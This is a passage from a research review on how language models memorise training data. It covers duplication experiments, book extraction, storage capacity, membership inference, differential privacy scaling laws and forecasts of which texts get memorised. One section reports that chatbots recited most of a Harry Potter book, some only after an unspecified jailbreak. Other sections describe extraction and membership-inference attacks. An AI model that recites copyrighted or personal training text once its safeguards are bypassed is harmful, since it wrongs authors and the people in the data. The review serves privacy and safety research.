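Studies of existing models have trouble separating the effect of repetition from that of predictability. Text that appears hundreds of times in a web collection is often a software licence or a page footer, which may be easy to predict anyway. Carlini and colleagues found, for example, that T5 memorised sequences with 138 to 158 copies more often than those with 159 to 196. The less repeated group consisted mainly of blank space.

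In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by planting the text themselves. They combined two model sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters) with two amounts of web text (100 billion and 500 billion tokens). For each combination they trained a standard model and a "perturbed" one with extra text mixed in, making eight models. The extra text included book and Wikipedia passages, invented biographies, court cases, chat logs and benchmark questions. They removed web documents that already contained any of these items, then randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The copies totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller training set, and did not noticeably affect the models' general performance.

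The number of copies of each item was chosen at random, so any difference between items with 0 copies and items with 64 must come from the copies. The items with 0 copies also control for guessing.

At the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter model on every task, and its memorisation became measurable at fewer copies. This controlled experiment confirms the direction of the earlier results, but two model sizes are too few to determine whether the growth is log-linear, a power law or something else.

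The same number of copies of a text had less effect in the larger training set. A password that appears once among 100 billion tokens is memorised more strongly than one that appears once among 500 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training set, and they recommend diluting sensitive text by training on more data.

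The researchers also trained six smaller models, with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, in which the planted text appeared only during one half or one quarter of training. The model that saw the text only in the first quarter had not memorised it by the end of training, but the model that saw it only in the last quarter memorised more than one that saw it throughout. Models evidently forget text that they stop seeing. This may also be why dilution reduces memorisation, since copies in a larger training set are further apart. The researchers tested only the smaller size, so it is unknown whether larger models forget as readily.

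Increasing model size makes training text easier to extract, while adding data can dilute a text and make it harder to extract. Developers usually increase both together, and the net effect probably depends on the kind of text. A letter posted online once will still appear only once in a training set five times larger, so it is diluted. A famous speech will also appear in many of the added pages, so it may not be diluted at all.

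Hubble also shows how much measured memorisation depends on the metric. On Wikipedia passages with four copies in the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had measurably lower loss than a model that had never seen them. An exact-match test found no difference until there were 16 copies. With 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who already knew most of the person's details could get the rest from the same model with close to 100% accuracy. Accuracy was considerably lower for an attacker who knew only the name.

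### When a paraphrase counts as a copy

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that what counts as a copy of a document depends on the model. They took 1,000 web documents and made altered versions, including translations into Chinese, French and German. For each version they computed the gradient, the direction in which training on that document would push the model's parameters. In small models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents. The two gradients became more similar in more capable models, so training on the translation was partly like training on the original again.

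Their theory expresses this as an effective number of documents:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents in training, K the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ the similarity between gradients of documents that share a meaning, from 0 to 1. Suppose a million documents contain 100,000 distinct meanings. If ρ is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 500,000 independent documents. If a more capable model raises ρ to 0.5, they are equivalent to about 167,000.

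Larger training sets also contain more near-duplicates than one would expect from small samples. Kazdan and colleagues measured how close in meaning each document was to its nearest neighbour in collections of up to 100 million documents. As the collections grew, this distance shrank along a power law at first, then much faster beyond 10 million documents. For machine-written text, the faster decline began at about a tenth of that size.

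The evidence does not establish that larger models memorise more because they in effect see more copies. Kazdan and colleagues measured gradients and loss but did not test extraction. The models they trained had 34 to 344 million parameters, too few to treat translations as duplicates, so they repeated exact documents as a stand-in. Like Lovelace and colleagues, they found that repetition raised loss more in larger models. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, similarly found that larger models tolerate fewer passes over a fixed set of text. But a model that sees a French translation of a web page can learn what the page says without learning its English wording, so translations might do little for word-for-word recitation.

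Wei and colleagues trained a version of Hubble on varied paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies, and attackers could still recover personal details from it. When the biographies were repeated many times, an attacker who knew only a name could recover more from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases than from the one trained on exact copies. An extraction test that looks for matching strings would miss this kind of memorisation, along with anything else a model stores but does not reproduce, so some researchers measure storage in bits instead.

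### Whole books and released models

The largest models in Hubble are small by current standards. The best evidence for bigger models comes from the 2025 book study by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, who tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. For each book, they calculated coverage, the share of its characters that fall within at least one 50-token passage the model would reproduce with a given probability.

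| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% probability | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
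| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Average extraction rates hide large differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, yet it had memorised *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book almost completely. Cooper and colleagues got it to generate a near-exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book. For most of the 200 books they tested, less than 2% of the text was extractable, even counting passages that the model reproduced only once in 1,000 attempts. A low average therefore doesn't rule out extensive memorisation of a popular book, and extreme cases like *Harry Potter* are weak evidence about obscure books.

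Larger models generally memorised more, but the table shows that the relation is loose for a single book. At the 50% level, Pythia 12B memorised twice as much of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim* as a model six times its size. Models of similar size differed even more. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49% of *The Alchemist*, against 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. It is unclear whether the Qwen and DeepSeek models were trained on the whole book.

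The Llama models are a more awkward case for any simple law, because one company trained them all on data that included Books3. Llama 3.1 70B is barely larger than Llama 1 65B, and its training set was over ten times larger, so a formula based only on parameters and tokens would predict less memorisation through dilution. But its coverage of *Harry Potter* at the 50% level is about ten times higher. Cooper and colleagues found that, across the family, newer versions usually memorise more from specific books than older versions of the same size. More copies and quotations in the larger training set, or extra passes over books, could explain this, but outsiders cannot check.

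Longer prompts can also extract more text. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage by Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token ones. For some other books, coverage levelled off well short of the full text as the prompts grew longer.

Companies add safety training and filters to commercial chatbots that are meant to stop them from reciting protected text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots that were in service in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok produced the text without a jailbreak. Claude and GPT-4.1 required one, and it took about 20 times as many attempts on GPT-4.1 as on Claude.

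*Harry Potter* was again an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text. They used different settings for each chatbot and warn against ranking the systems by these figures. The results cannot extend a scaling curve because the companies do not publish the models' sizes. The amount recovered also depends on both what a model has stored and whether it refuses to output it. GPT-4.1 recited most of the first chapter and then refused to continue, so its 4% may reflect its refusals more than how much it had memorised.

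## Storage capacity, membership inference and privacy budgets

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many bits of its training data a model can hold, whether or not it outputs them. It then uses model size and dataset size to predict when an outsider can tell whether a given text was in the training set.

### Memorisation as compression

Their definition relies on the fact that the better a model predicts a text, the smaller the file it can compress that text into. Arithmetic coding, a compression technique that works with any language model, stores a text in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to the text. For example, a text with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes about 10 bits.

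A model can predict a text well because it has stored that text or because it knows the language. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues use a second model, the reference, to stand for general knowledge. When they work with real text, the reference is a model trained on much more data. They define the unintended memorisation of a text as

bits needed with the reference alone − bits needed with the better of the two models

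Suppose a diary entry takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the model under test. The tested model has memorised 50 bits of it. If the tested model needs 220 bits, the reference model encodes the entry better and the result is zero. Any other information the tested model has about the text, such as the answer to a sum it could compute, counts as generalisation. The measure depends on the reference model, since a weak one makes ordinary knowledge look like memorisation.

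### Random strings and the 3.6-bit estimate

Random text has no patterns to generalise from, so anything a model learns about a particular random string must be memorisation. Morris and colleagues drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, which gives 11 bits per token and 704 bits per 64-token sequence. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on datasets of increasing size, for a million steps each. The models stored small datasets completely, but beyond a certain dataset size the total bits stored stopped rising. The researchers took this maximum as the model's capacity.

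Capacity grew in proportion to model size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure predicted the total stored to within about 2% on average when sequence length or vocabulary size changed.

Individual designs varied more, from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter. Those models used 16 bits per parameter. Doubling this to 32 raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits do not store training data. These figures are minimums, because training may not find the most efficient way to store a dataset.

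### When the data exceed capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on deduplicated web text. Unintended memorisation rose with the size of the dataset until the model reached capacity, then fell. Loss on unseen text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern known as double descent. The researchers suggest that a model without room for every passage has to share information between passages, and that this sharing produces generalisation.

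Extraction followed the same pattern. Given 32-token prompts, the models could complete every sequence in the smallest datasets. On the largest datasets, they completed training sequences about as often as unseen ones, so generalisation explained nearly all of the successful completions.

Current models are far past this point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters has a capacity of 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, that is 0.0019 bits per token, or about 2 bits for a 1,000-token document. Storing the document word for word would take about 2,900 bits if the model's general knowledge left a loss of 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token. The calculation applies a law fitted on models of up to 20 million parameters to one 400 times larger, but even a large error in the constant would leave the average tiny.

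### Other estimates of capacity

Two earlier studies counted facts rather than strings. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and found that they stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. Their measure counts knowledge that a model can use to answer questions, whether or not it can recite the original sentence. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced that drop to a factor of two.

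Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used a real table of company information. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could learn with at least 95% accuracy, and found that it grew linearly with model size. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters (leaving out the embedding table) also predicted one with 308 million, which is a fair test of extrapolation. The effect of training time followed

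C = C* − α·exp(−β × epochs)

where C* is the capacity after unlimited training, an epoch is one pass over the data, and α and β are constants. Capacity levelled off at about 1,000 epochs. From a similar fit, Lu and colleagues estimated that storing all 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take a trillion parameters and 100 epochs.

More recent work suggests that poor tuning distorted some of these results. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. They tuned the training settings extensively and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times. The width needed (the number of values that represent each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. When they tuned just the learning rate and batch size, it grew as a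 power law with an exponent of about 0.75.

This logarithmic growth is in width, so it does not necessarily contradict a linear law for total parameters. Each new name in the dataset also added a row to the embedding table, which held 99% of the parameters at 49,920 facts. Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest datasets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate. They did not test whether width would still grow logarithmically with a table of fixed size.

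The constant also depends on what the model has to store. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a capacity test that used random labels instead of random strings and gave 0.78 bits per parameter. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), a small set of parameters added to an existing model stored at least 2.00 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the main estimates as a range of 2 to 4 bits. The linear growth of capacity with parameter count has held up better than any particular constant. At 0.78 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model would have a capacity of 0.8 gigabytes, and the average per token would still be far below a hundredth of a bit.

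### How a model with so little room can recite a book

An average of 0.002 bits per token is compatible with a model reciting most of a *Harry Potter* novel, because a novel takes up very little space. At 2.9 bits per token, a book of 100,000 tokens needs about 36 kilobytes, a hundred-thousandth of the 3.6 gigabytes in the example. If the model used all its capacity for verbatim text, it could hold 10 billion tokens, or 0.07% of its training data.

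Training also favours storing repeated text. Memorising a passage takes up the same space whether it appears once or 1,000 times, but it lowers the loss at every appearance. If a passage appears only once, using that space for general patterns usually lowers the loss more. This is consistent with the results of Carlini's team and of Hubble, in which extraction rose steeply with duplication.

Unusual text can take up capacity even when it isn't repeated. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their text, yet a model trained past its capacity still memorised a few sequences strongly. Of the 20 most memorised, 17 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, which were rare in the mostly English dataset. Given a single token, the model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full. General knowledge of English does little to compress such text, so memorising it reduces the loss more. A bound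 on total capacity limits how much a model can memorise altogether, but it doesn't guarantee that the model won't memorise a particular document.

### A law for membership inference

Membership inference requires a model to store much less of a text than recitation does, since a little information may be enough to show that the model was trained on it. In one experiment by Morris and colleagues, a membership inference attack scored 0.97 out of 1 on a model from which they could extract nothing.

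The attack simply sets a cutoff and classes any text with a loss below it as training data. The researchers score it by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that really were in the training data with the share of training texts that the attack flags. Flipping a coin scores 0.5 when half the texts are members. Their law is

F1 = ½(1 + c₁·σ(c₂(Capacity/|D| + c₃)))

|D| is the size of the dataset, so the fraction measures how much room the model has for each training example. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The constant c₂ sets how steeply the score changes, c₃ sets where the change happens, and c₁ stretches the curve so that the score is close to 1 for a very small dataset. The ½ and the 1 keep it from falling below 0.5. Unlike a power law, this formula therefore respects both a floor and (nearly) a ceiling.

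The published constants, c₁ = 1.34, c₂ = −0.034 and c₃ = −33.14, do not work in the formula as printed. They give a score of about 1 for an infinite dataset, when it should be 0.5. A corrected version reproduces the paper's predictions:

F1 = ½(1 + 1.34·σ(−33.14(r − 0.034)))

Here r is the number of 64-token training sequences per parameter. Compared with the printed version, the fraction is inverted, parameters replace capacity, and the values of c₂ and c₃ are swapped.

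Morris and colleagues tested the law on two larger models, with 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters. They chose dataset sizes for which the law predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95.

| Training tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Measured, 124 million parameters | Measured, 1.56 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.534 | 0.546 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.657 | 0.711 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.980 | 0.959 |

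The researchers describe the predictions as generally within 1.5 points, but the average error is about 3 points and the largest is 9, in the middle row, where the curve is steepest. Still, the law correctly predicted the shape of the decline, even though the larger model has over 70 times as many parameters as the largest in the random-string experiments. Few proposed laws for risk have passed a comparable test.

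At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, the law predicts a score within a thousandth of 0.5. The 8-billion-parameter model in the example has 1,875 tokens per parameter. For an average text that appears once, this attack should be no better than guessing.

### What a stronger attack can find

A single cutoff is a crude test, since some texts have a low loss only because they are easy to predict. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) uses an attack called LiRA that corrects for this. The attacker trains many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of texts, so any given text is in the training data of some models but not others. Comparing the two groups' losses on that text shows how much training on it typically lowers the loss. The attacker then checks which group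 the target model's loss resembles.

Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models per attack, on target models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They report the AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random training text higher than a random unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The target models were trained for one epoch at 20 tokens per parameter, where the law of Morris and colleagues predicts that the simpler attack will fail.

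LiRA did better than guessing at every model size, but its AUC never reached 0.7. The AUC was 0.592 at 10 million parameters, 0.699 at 85 million and 0.689 at 302 million. It then fell to 0.547 at 489 million, recovered to 0.654 at 604 million and fell again to 0.553 at 1 billion. The researchers had expected it to stay roughly flat because data grew in proportion to model size, and they have no firm explanation for the swings. No simple formula in model size fits these results, and extrapolating from the smaller models alone would have given poor predictions for the larger ones.

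The trend was clearer with the data held fixed at about 8.3 million training examples, where larger models were consistently more vulnerable. Repetition also helped the attacker. The attack on a 44-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. Both results are consistent with vulnerability depending on model capacity per training example.

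Another result fits that idea less well. Among 140-million-parameter models trained for one epoch, vulnerability peaked at about 1 million examples and was lower for smaller and larger datasets. Morris's team, by contrast, trained their small models for a fixed, large number of steps, so those models saw a small dataset many times. A single pass over a few examples may not train a model enough to make those examples detectable. A law based only on capacity and dataset size would not account for this effect of training length.

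Membership inference and extraction can also pick out different texts. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest on one model, 713 were training data. Extracting the easiest of those would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

LiRA takes a lot of compute, because the attacker has to train many models like the target. Almost no one but the developer could do this for a large commercial model. Hayes and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on what attacks using less compute could achieve in the same setting. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so more effort on this attack would not have changed the results much.

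### Adding a privacy budget to the loss law

Developers can also limit memorisation in advance. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single record has much influence on the trained model. For any two datasets that differ by one person's data, and any set of possible results, a private training method must satisfy

Pr(result with the person) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result without the person) + δ

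and the same inequality with the two datasets exchanged. The privacy budget, ε, sets how much influence the method permits, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With ε = 1, one person's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000.

The usual method for private training computes a separate gradient for each example and shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, which limits how much one example can change the model. It then averages the gradients over a batch and adds random noise. The noise matters less when the batch is large, so learning depends mainly on the noise-batch ratio, the size of the noise relative to the averaged gradient.

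McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how this ratio affects loss. They trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and 18 levels of noise. Their simplest formula adds a term to the familiar law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + C·s^g

Here s is the noise-batch ratio and D counts examples rather than tokens. The law depends on the permitted privacy loss, ε, through s. Standard software uses ε, the number of people in the dataset, the batch size and the number of training steps to calculate the s that the guarantee requires.

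This formula worked at low noise but failed at high noise, where loss follows an S-shaped curve. A better version first passes s through such a curve and multiplies the noise term by N^0.07, which makes that term about 17% larger for a model ten times the size. McKenna and colleagues considered even this version somewhat ad hoc, so they interpolated between measurements for their main results.

### The cost in compute

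Private training needs enormous batches to average out the added noise, which leaves less compute for a larger model. Clipping and adding noise take little extra compute per token. With 10^22 FLOPs, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with roughly 10 billion without privacy.

Extra compute also stops helping at some point. The table gives McKenna and colleagues' estimates of that point when each person contributes one 512-token sequence.

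| People in the dataset | ε | Compute at which gains stop (FLOPs) | Best model size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10^19 | 17 million | 3.73 |
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10^20 | 49 million | 2.81 |
| 10 million | 16 | 2.0 × 10^21 | 70 million | 2.15 |
| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 130 million | 2.26 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 8.5 × 10^22 | 330 million | 1.36 |

At ε = 1, training on data from ten times as many people lowers the loss almost as much as raising ε to 16. A developer with little data therefore cannot get both strong privacy and low loss just by adding compute. Weakening the privacy guarantee does not quickly restore normal scaling. Even at ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more as it did at ε = 1 than as it does in ordinary training.

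These estimates come from one family of models and one dataset. The researchers also assumed that batch size matters only through the noise-batch ratio, which is not quite true. In a check, smaller batches sometimes gave lower loss at the same ratio, for reasons they could not find.

Google then used a modified version of the law to plan VaultGemma, a private model with 1 billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports that the final loss was within 1% of the prediction. This is only one run, but the prediction was made in advance, and laws for memorisation mostly lack such forecasts.

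VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. That is 53 trillion tokens, or about 53,000 per parameter, and the usual 6ND estimate puts the training compute at 3.2 × 10^23 FLOPs. Chinchilla has 70 times as many parameters but used less than twice as much compute. An ordinary model of VaultGemma's size would need about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs at 20 tokens per parameter, although developers often train small models for much longer.

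VaultGemma scored 11.2% on a trivia test, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and 6.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, VaultGemma scored 39.1%, below both Gemma 3 (61.0%) and GPT-2 (47.9%). *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma's factual accuracy when writing about science averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between the two models, because Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training recipe.

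The VaultGemma Team found no memorisation when they tested about a million training samples with 50-token prompts, even counting near matches. Every earlier Gemma model had shown some. This result puts the true rate below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence.

The formal guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each 1,024-token sequence, not for each person or document. Some documents appeared up to seven times in the training mixture, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. Seven copies together could have an ε of 14, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of over a million. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a Google blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain that the model essentially cannot supply a fact found in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. The guarantee is therefore weakest for repeated text, which is also the text that ordinary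 models memorise most.

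## Predicting which texts a larger model will memorise

Scaling laws for extraction rates and capacity predict how much text a model will memorise in total. A developer could correctly forecast that a model will memorise 1% of its training text and still not know whether a particular patient's letter is in that 1%.

Average memorisation is easier to forecast than memorisation of individual texts. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, estimated how much training on a batch of text improves a model's predictions of that text. They compared the change in the model's loss on the batch with the change over the same period on text it never trained on. The average effect followed a similar pattern across the Pythia models, so researchers could use small models to predict it for larger ones. But the comparison works only for groups of texts, so the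 paper gives no estimate for any single text.

### Using a small model's list as the forecast

The obvious way to predict whether a large model will memorise a particular text is to train a small model on the same data and see whether it memorises that text. Suppose the small model memorises 100 texts and the large one memorises 400, with 90 in common. Precision is the share of the small model's memorised texts that the large model also memorises, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Recall is the share of the large model's memorised texts that the small model also memorises, here 90 out of 400, or 22.5%.

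In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues used the texts each smaller Pythia model had memorised to predict which texts the 12-billion-parameter model had memorised. The Pythia models all trained on the same text in the same order. The researchers measured memorisation by greedy extraction, with prompts and continuations of 32 tokens each.

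| Model used for the forecast | Precision | Recall | Length of its list relative to the 12B model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.956 | 0.197 | 0.21 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.948 | 0.289 | 0.30 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.940 | 0.401 | 0.43 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.931 | 0.512 | 0.55 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.926 | 0.554 | 0.60 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.909 | 0.658 | 0.72 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.884 | 0.795 | 0.90 |

Small models rarely flag the wrong texts, but they miss many of the right ones, mostly because they memorise fewer sequences than the 12B model. The last column, recall divided by precision, gives the ratio. The 70M model memorises about a fifth as many sequences, so it could not flag more than a fifth of those the 12B model memorises even if every one of its guesses were right.

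For someone protecting private data, recall matters much more than precision. Missing a text means paying for a large model that then leaks it, while a false alarm only means dropping a text that was safe to keep or abandoning a cheap test run. If the 12B model is going to memorise 1,000 private records, a test with the 1.4B model would flag about 554 of them and leave about 446 in the training data.

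Biderman and colleagues also tested whether the texts a large model had memorised partway through training predicted those it would have memorised by the end. For the 12B model, recall was only 0.50 after 16% of training and 0.92 after 86%. The fully trained 1B model did about as well as the 16% checkpoint with half the compute. An earlier draft had reported much higher recall for these checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code, and the corrected results are largely negative. The researchers still suggested putting sensitive text early in the training data, so that a partial run would give some warning that the model was memorising it. Their suggestion relied on an earlier finding that a text's position in training doesn't affect whether the model memorises it, but Lesci and colleagues later found that position has a substantial effect.

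The labels for which sequences a model has memorised are less reliable than they look. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) reran the same Pythia models on sequences from the 2023 lists. The models failed to reproduce between 10% and 20% of the supposedly memorised sequences exactly. They still got nearly all the tokens right, so Eichin and colleagues attribute the failures to small numerical differences between hardware and software set-ups, which can change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely. In effect, a model predicted its own list with a recall of 0.8 to 0.9, so no forecast of exact matches can be expected to reach a recall of 1. The 6.9B model's 0.795 looks better against that range, though the comparison is loose because Eichin's team left out code and repetitive sequences and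 did not test the 12B model.

### Predicting from a model's first reaction to a text

A more recent approach does much better, though on a different problem, predicting memorisation during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, often private dataset. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) asked whether a developer could tell, before fine-tuning a model, which texts it would memorise.

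They measured six things about each text using only the original model:

- how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it
- its perplexity
- how unevenly the loss is spread over its tokens
- the size of its gradient
- how much the loss on the text falls after a single training step on that text alone, both in absolute terms and relative to the starting loss (two measures)

Next they fine-tuned the model once on a million sequences and recorded which ones it could then reproduce, using 50-token prompts and 50-token continuations. They excluded text that the model could reproduce before fine-tuning. A classifier built from many small decision trees learned to predict from the six measurements which sequences the model would reproduce.

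The table gives results for Pythia 1.4B. AUC measures how well the classifier ranks memorised texts above the rest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The recall columns come from a second fine-tuning run on a million new sequences. They show how much of the memorised text a developer would find by inspecting the 1% or 10% of sequences that the classifier ranks as riskiest.

| Fine-tuning text | Share memorised | AUC | Recall, inspecting 1% | Recall, inspecting 10% |
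|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.015% | 0.997 | 94.6% | 100.0% |
| PG-19 (books) | 0.053% | 0.999 | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 0.31% | 0.983 | 73.5% | 92.1% |
| The Stack (code) | 2.56% | 0.944 | 32.8% | 75.3% |
| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 4.09% | 0.900 | 7.2% | 37.5% |
| Enron (emails) | 4.59% | 0.985 | not tested | not tested |

Results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B were similar. Across the three models and six datasets, AUC was at least 0.9 in 14 of 18 cases, and the lowest was 0.850, for Llama on Enron.

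Some of the low recall on WildChat is unavoidable. About 3.9% of the new conversations ended up memorised, so a perfect ranking would put only about a quarter of them in the top 1%. It would put all of them in the top 10%, where the classifier put 37.5%. Part of the gap comes from duplicates, which were excluded from the AUC calculation but included in the recall test. With duplicates included, the number of copies of a text and its compressibility together gave an AUC of 0.96 on WildChat, compared with 0.79 for the loss-based measurements. For developers with chat logs, counting copies is therefore a better first step than more elaborate methods.

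The near-perfect results on web pages may not hold for rarer text. The examples of memorised FineWeb text that Borkar and colleagues print are cookie notices, legal disclaimers, Bible verses and a passage of the Declaration of Independence. The original model had probably seen most of these many times, so it is unsurprising that the classifier can identify them from the model's behaviour. It is less clear that the classifier would do as well on a phone number that appears on only one page.

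Still, the forecasts are accurate enough to help reduce memorisation. Removing the 10% of sequences with the highest predicted risk and fine-tuning Qwen 1.5B again cut the memorisation rate from 3.72% to 1.87% on code, from 4.87% to 2.90% on chats, and to zero on web pages and books. Removing a random 10% changed the rate by at most 7% in relative terms. The model's perplexity on similar text rose by at most 1.6%.

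Compute may be a bigger obstacle than accuracy. Over the whole project, the six measurements took about 1,100 GPU hours, while all the fine-tuning and memorisation tests took about 370. A developer with one dataset might use less compute by fine-tuning the model, seeing what it memorised, and starting again without those texts. The measurements based on loss need much less compute than those that need gradients, and on Pythia they gave AUCs of 0.865 to 0.995 by themselves.

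### Transfer to larger models

The classifier is more useful if a developer can train it once and reuse it. On Pythia, a classifier trained on one kind of text had an AUC of at least 0.907 on any other kind except WildChat, where it scored 0.765 to 0.849. Moving a classifier from one model family to another lowered the average AUC only from 0.964 to 0.924.

Transfer to larger models is weaker than transfer to smaller ones. Borkar and colleagues trained a classifier on what Qwen 2.5 0.5B memorised and used it to predict what the 14B model would memorise from the same data. The AUC was 0.965 on web pages, 0.909 on code and 0.734 on chats, compared with 0.999, 0.971 and 0.827 when predicting from 14B to 0.5B. As with Pythia, the large model memorised most of what the small one did, in this case 93% to 95%. It also memorised kinds of text that the small model never did, so a classifier trained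 on the small model's results has no memorised examples of them.

On code, however, little of the decline seems to come from the transfer. A classifier trained on the 14B model's results also had an AUC of 0.909, down from 0.969 for one trained and tested on the 0.5B model. Larger models memorise less predictable text. Even with a classifier trained for each size, the 10% of code rated riskiest contained 81.5% of what the 0.5B model memorised but only 57.7% of what the 14B model did.

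### How the fine-tuning rate grows with size

In the same experiments, Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on identical data and fitted a power law in model size, N^b, to the overall memorisation rate.

| Fine-tuning text | Exponent b | 95% interval | Growth for a tenfold larger model | R², power law | R², log-linear law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
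| The Stack | 0.43 | 0.15 to 0.72 | 2.7 times | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| WildChat | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.63 | 2.5 times | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| FineWeb | 0.83 | 0.74 to 0.92 | 6.8 times | 0.997 | 0.83 |

The power law has a higher R², the share of the variation that a fit explains, on all three datasets. In pretraining, by contrast, Carlini and colleagues found a log-linear law. The two results may not conflict, because the rates here are mostly below 10%, where an S-shaped curve would still be getting steeper.

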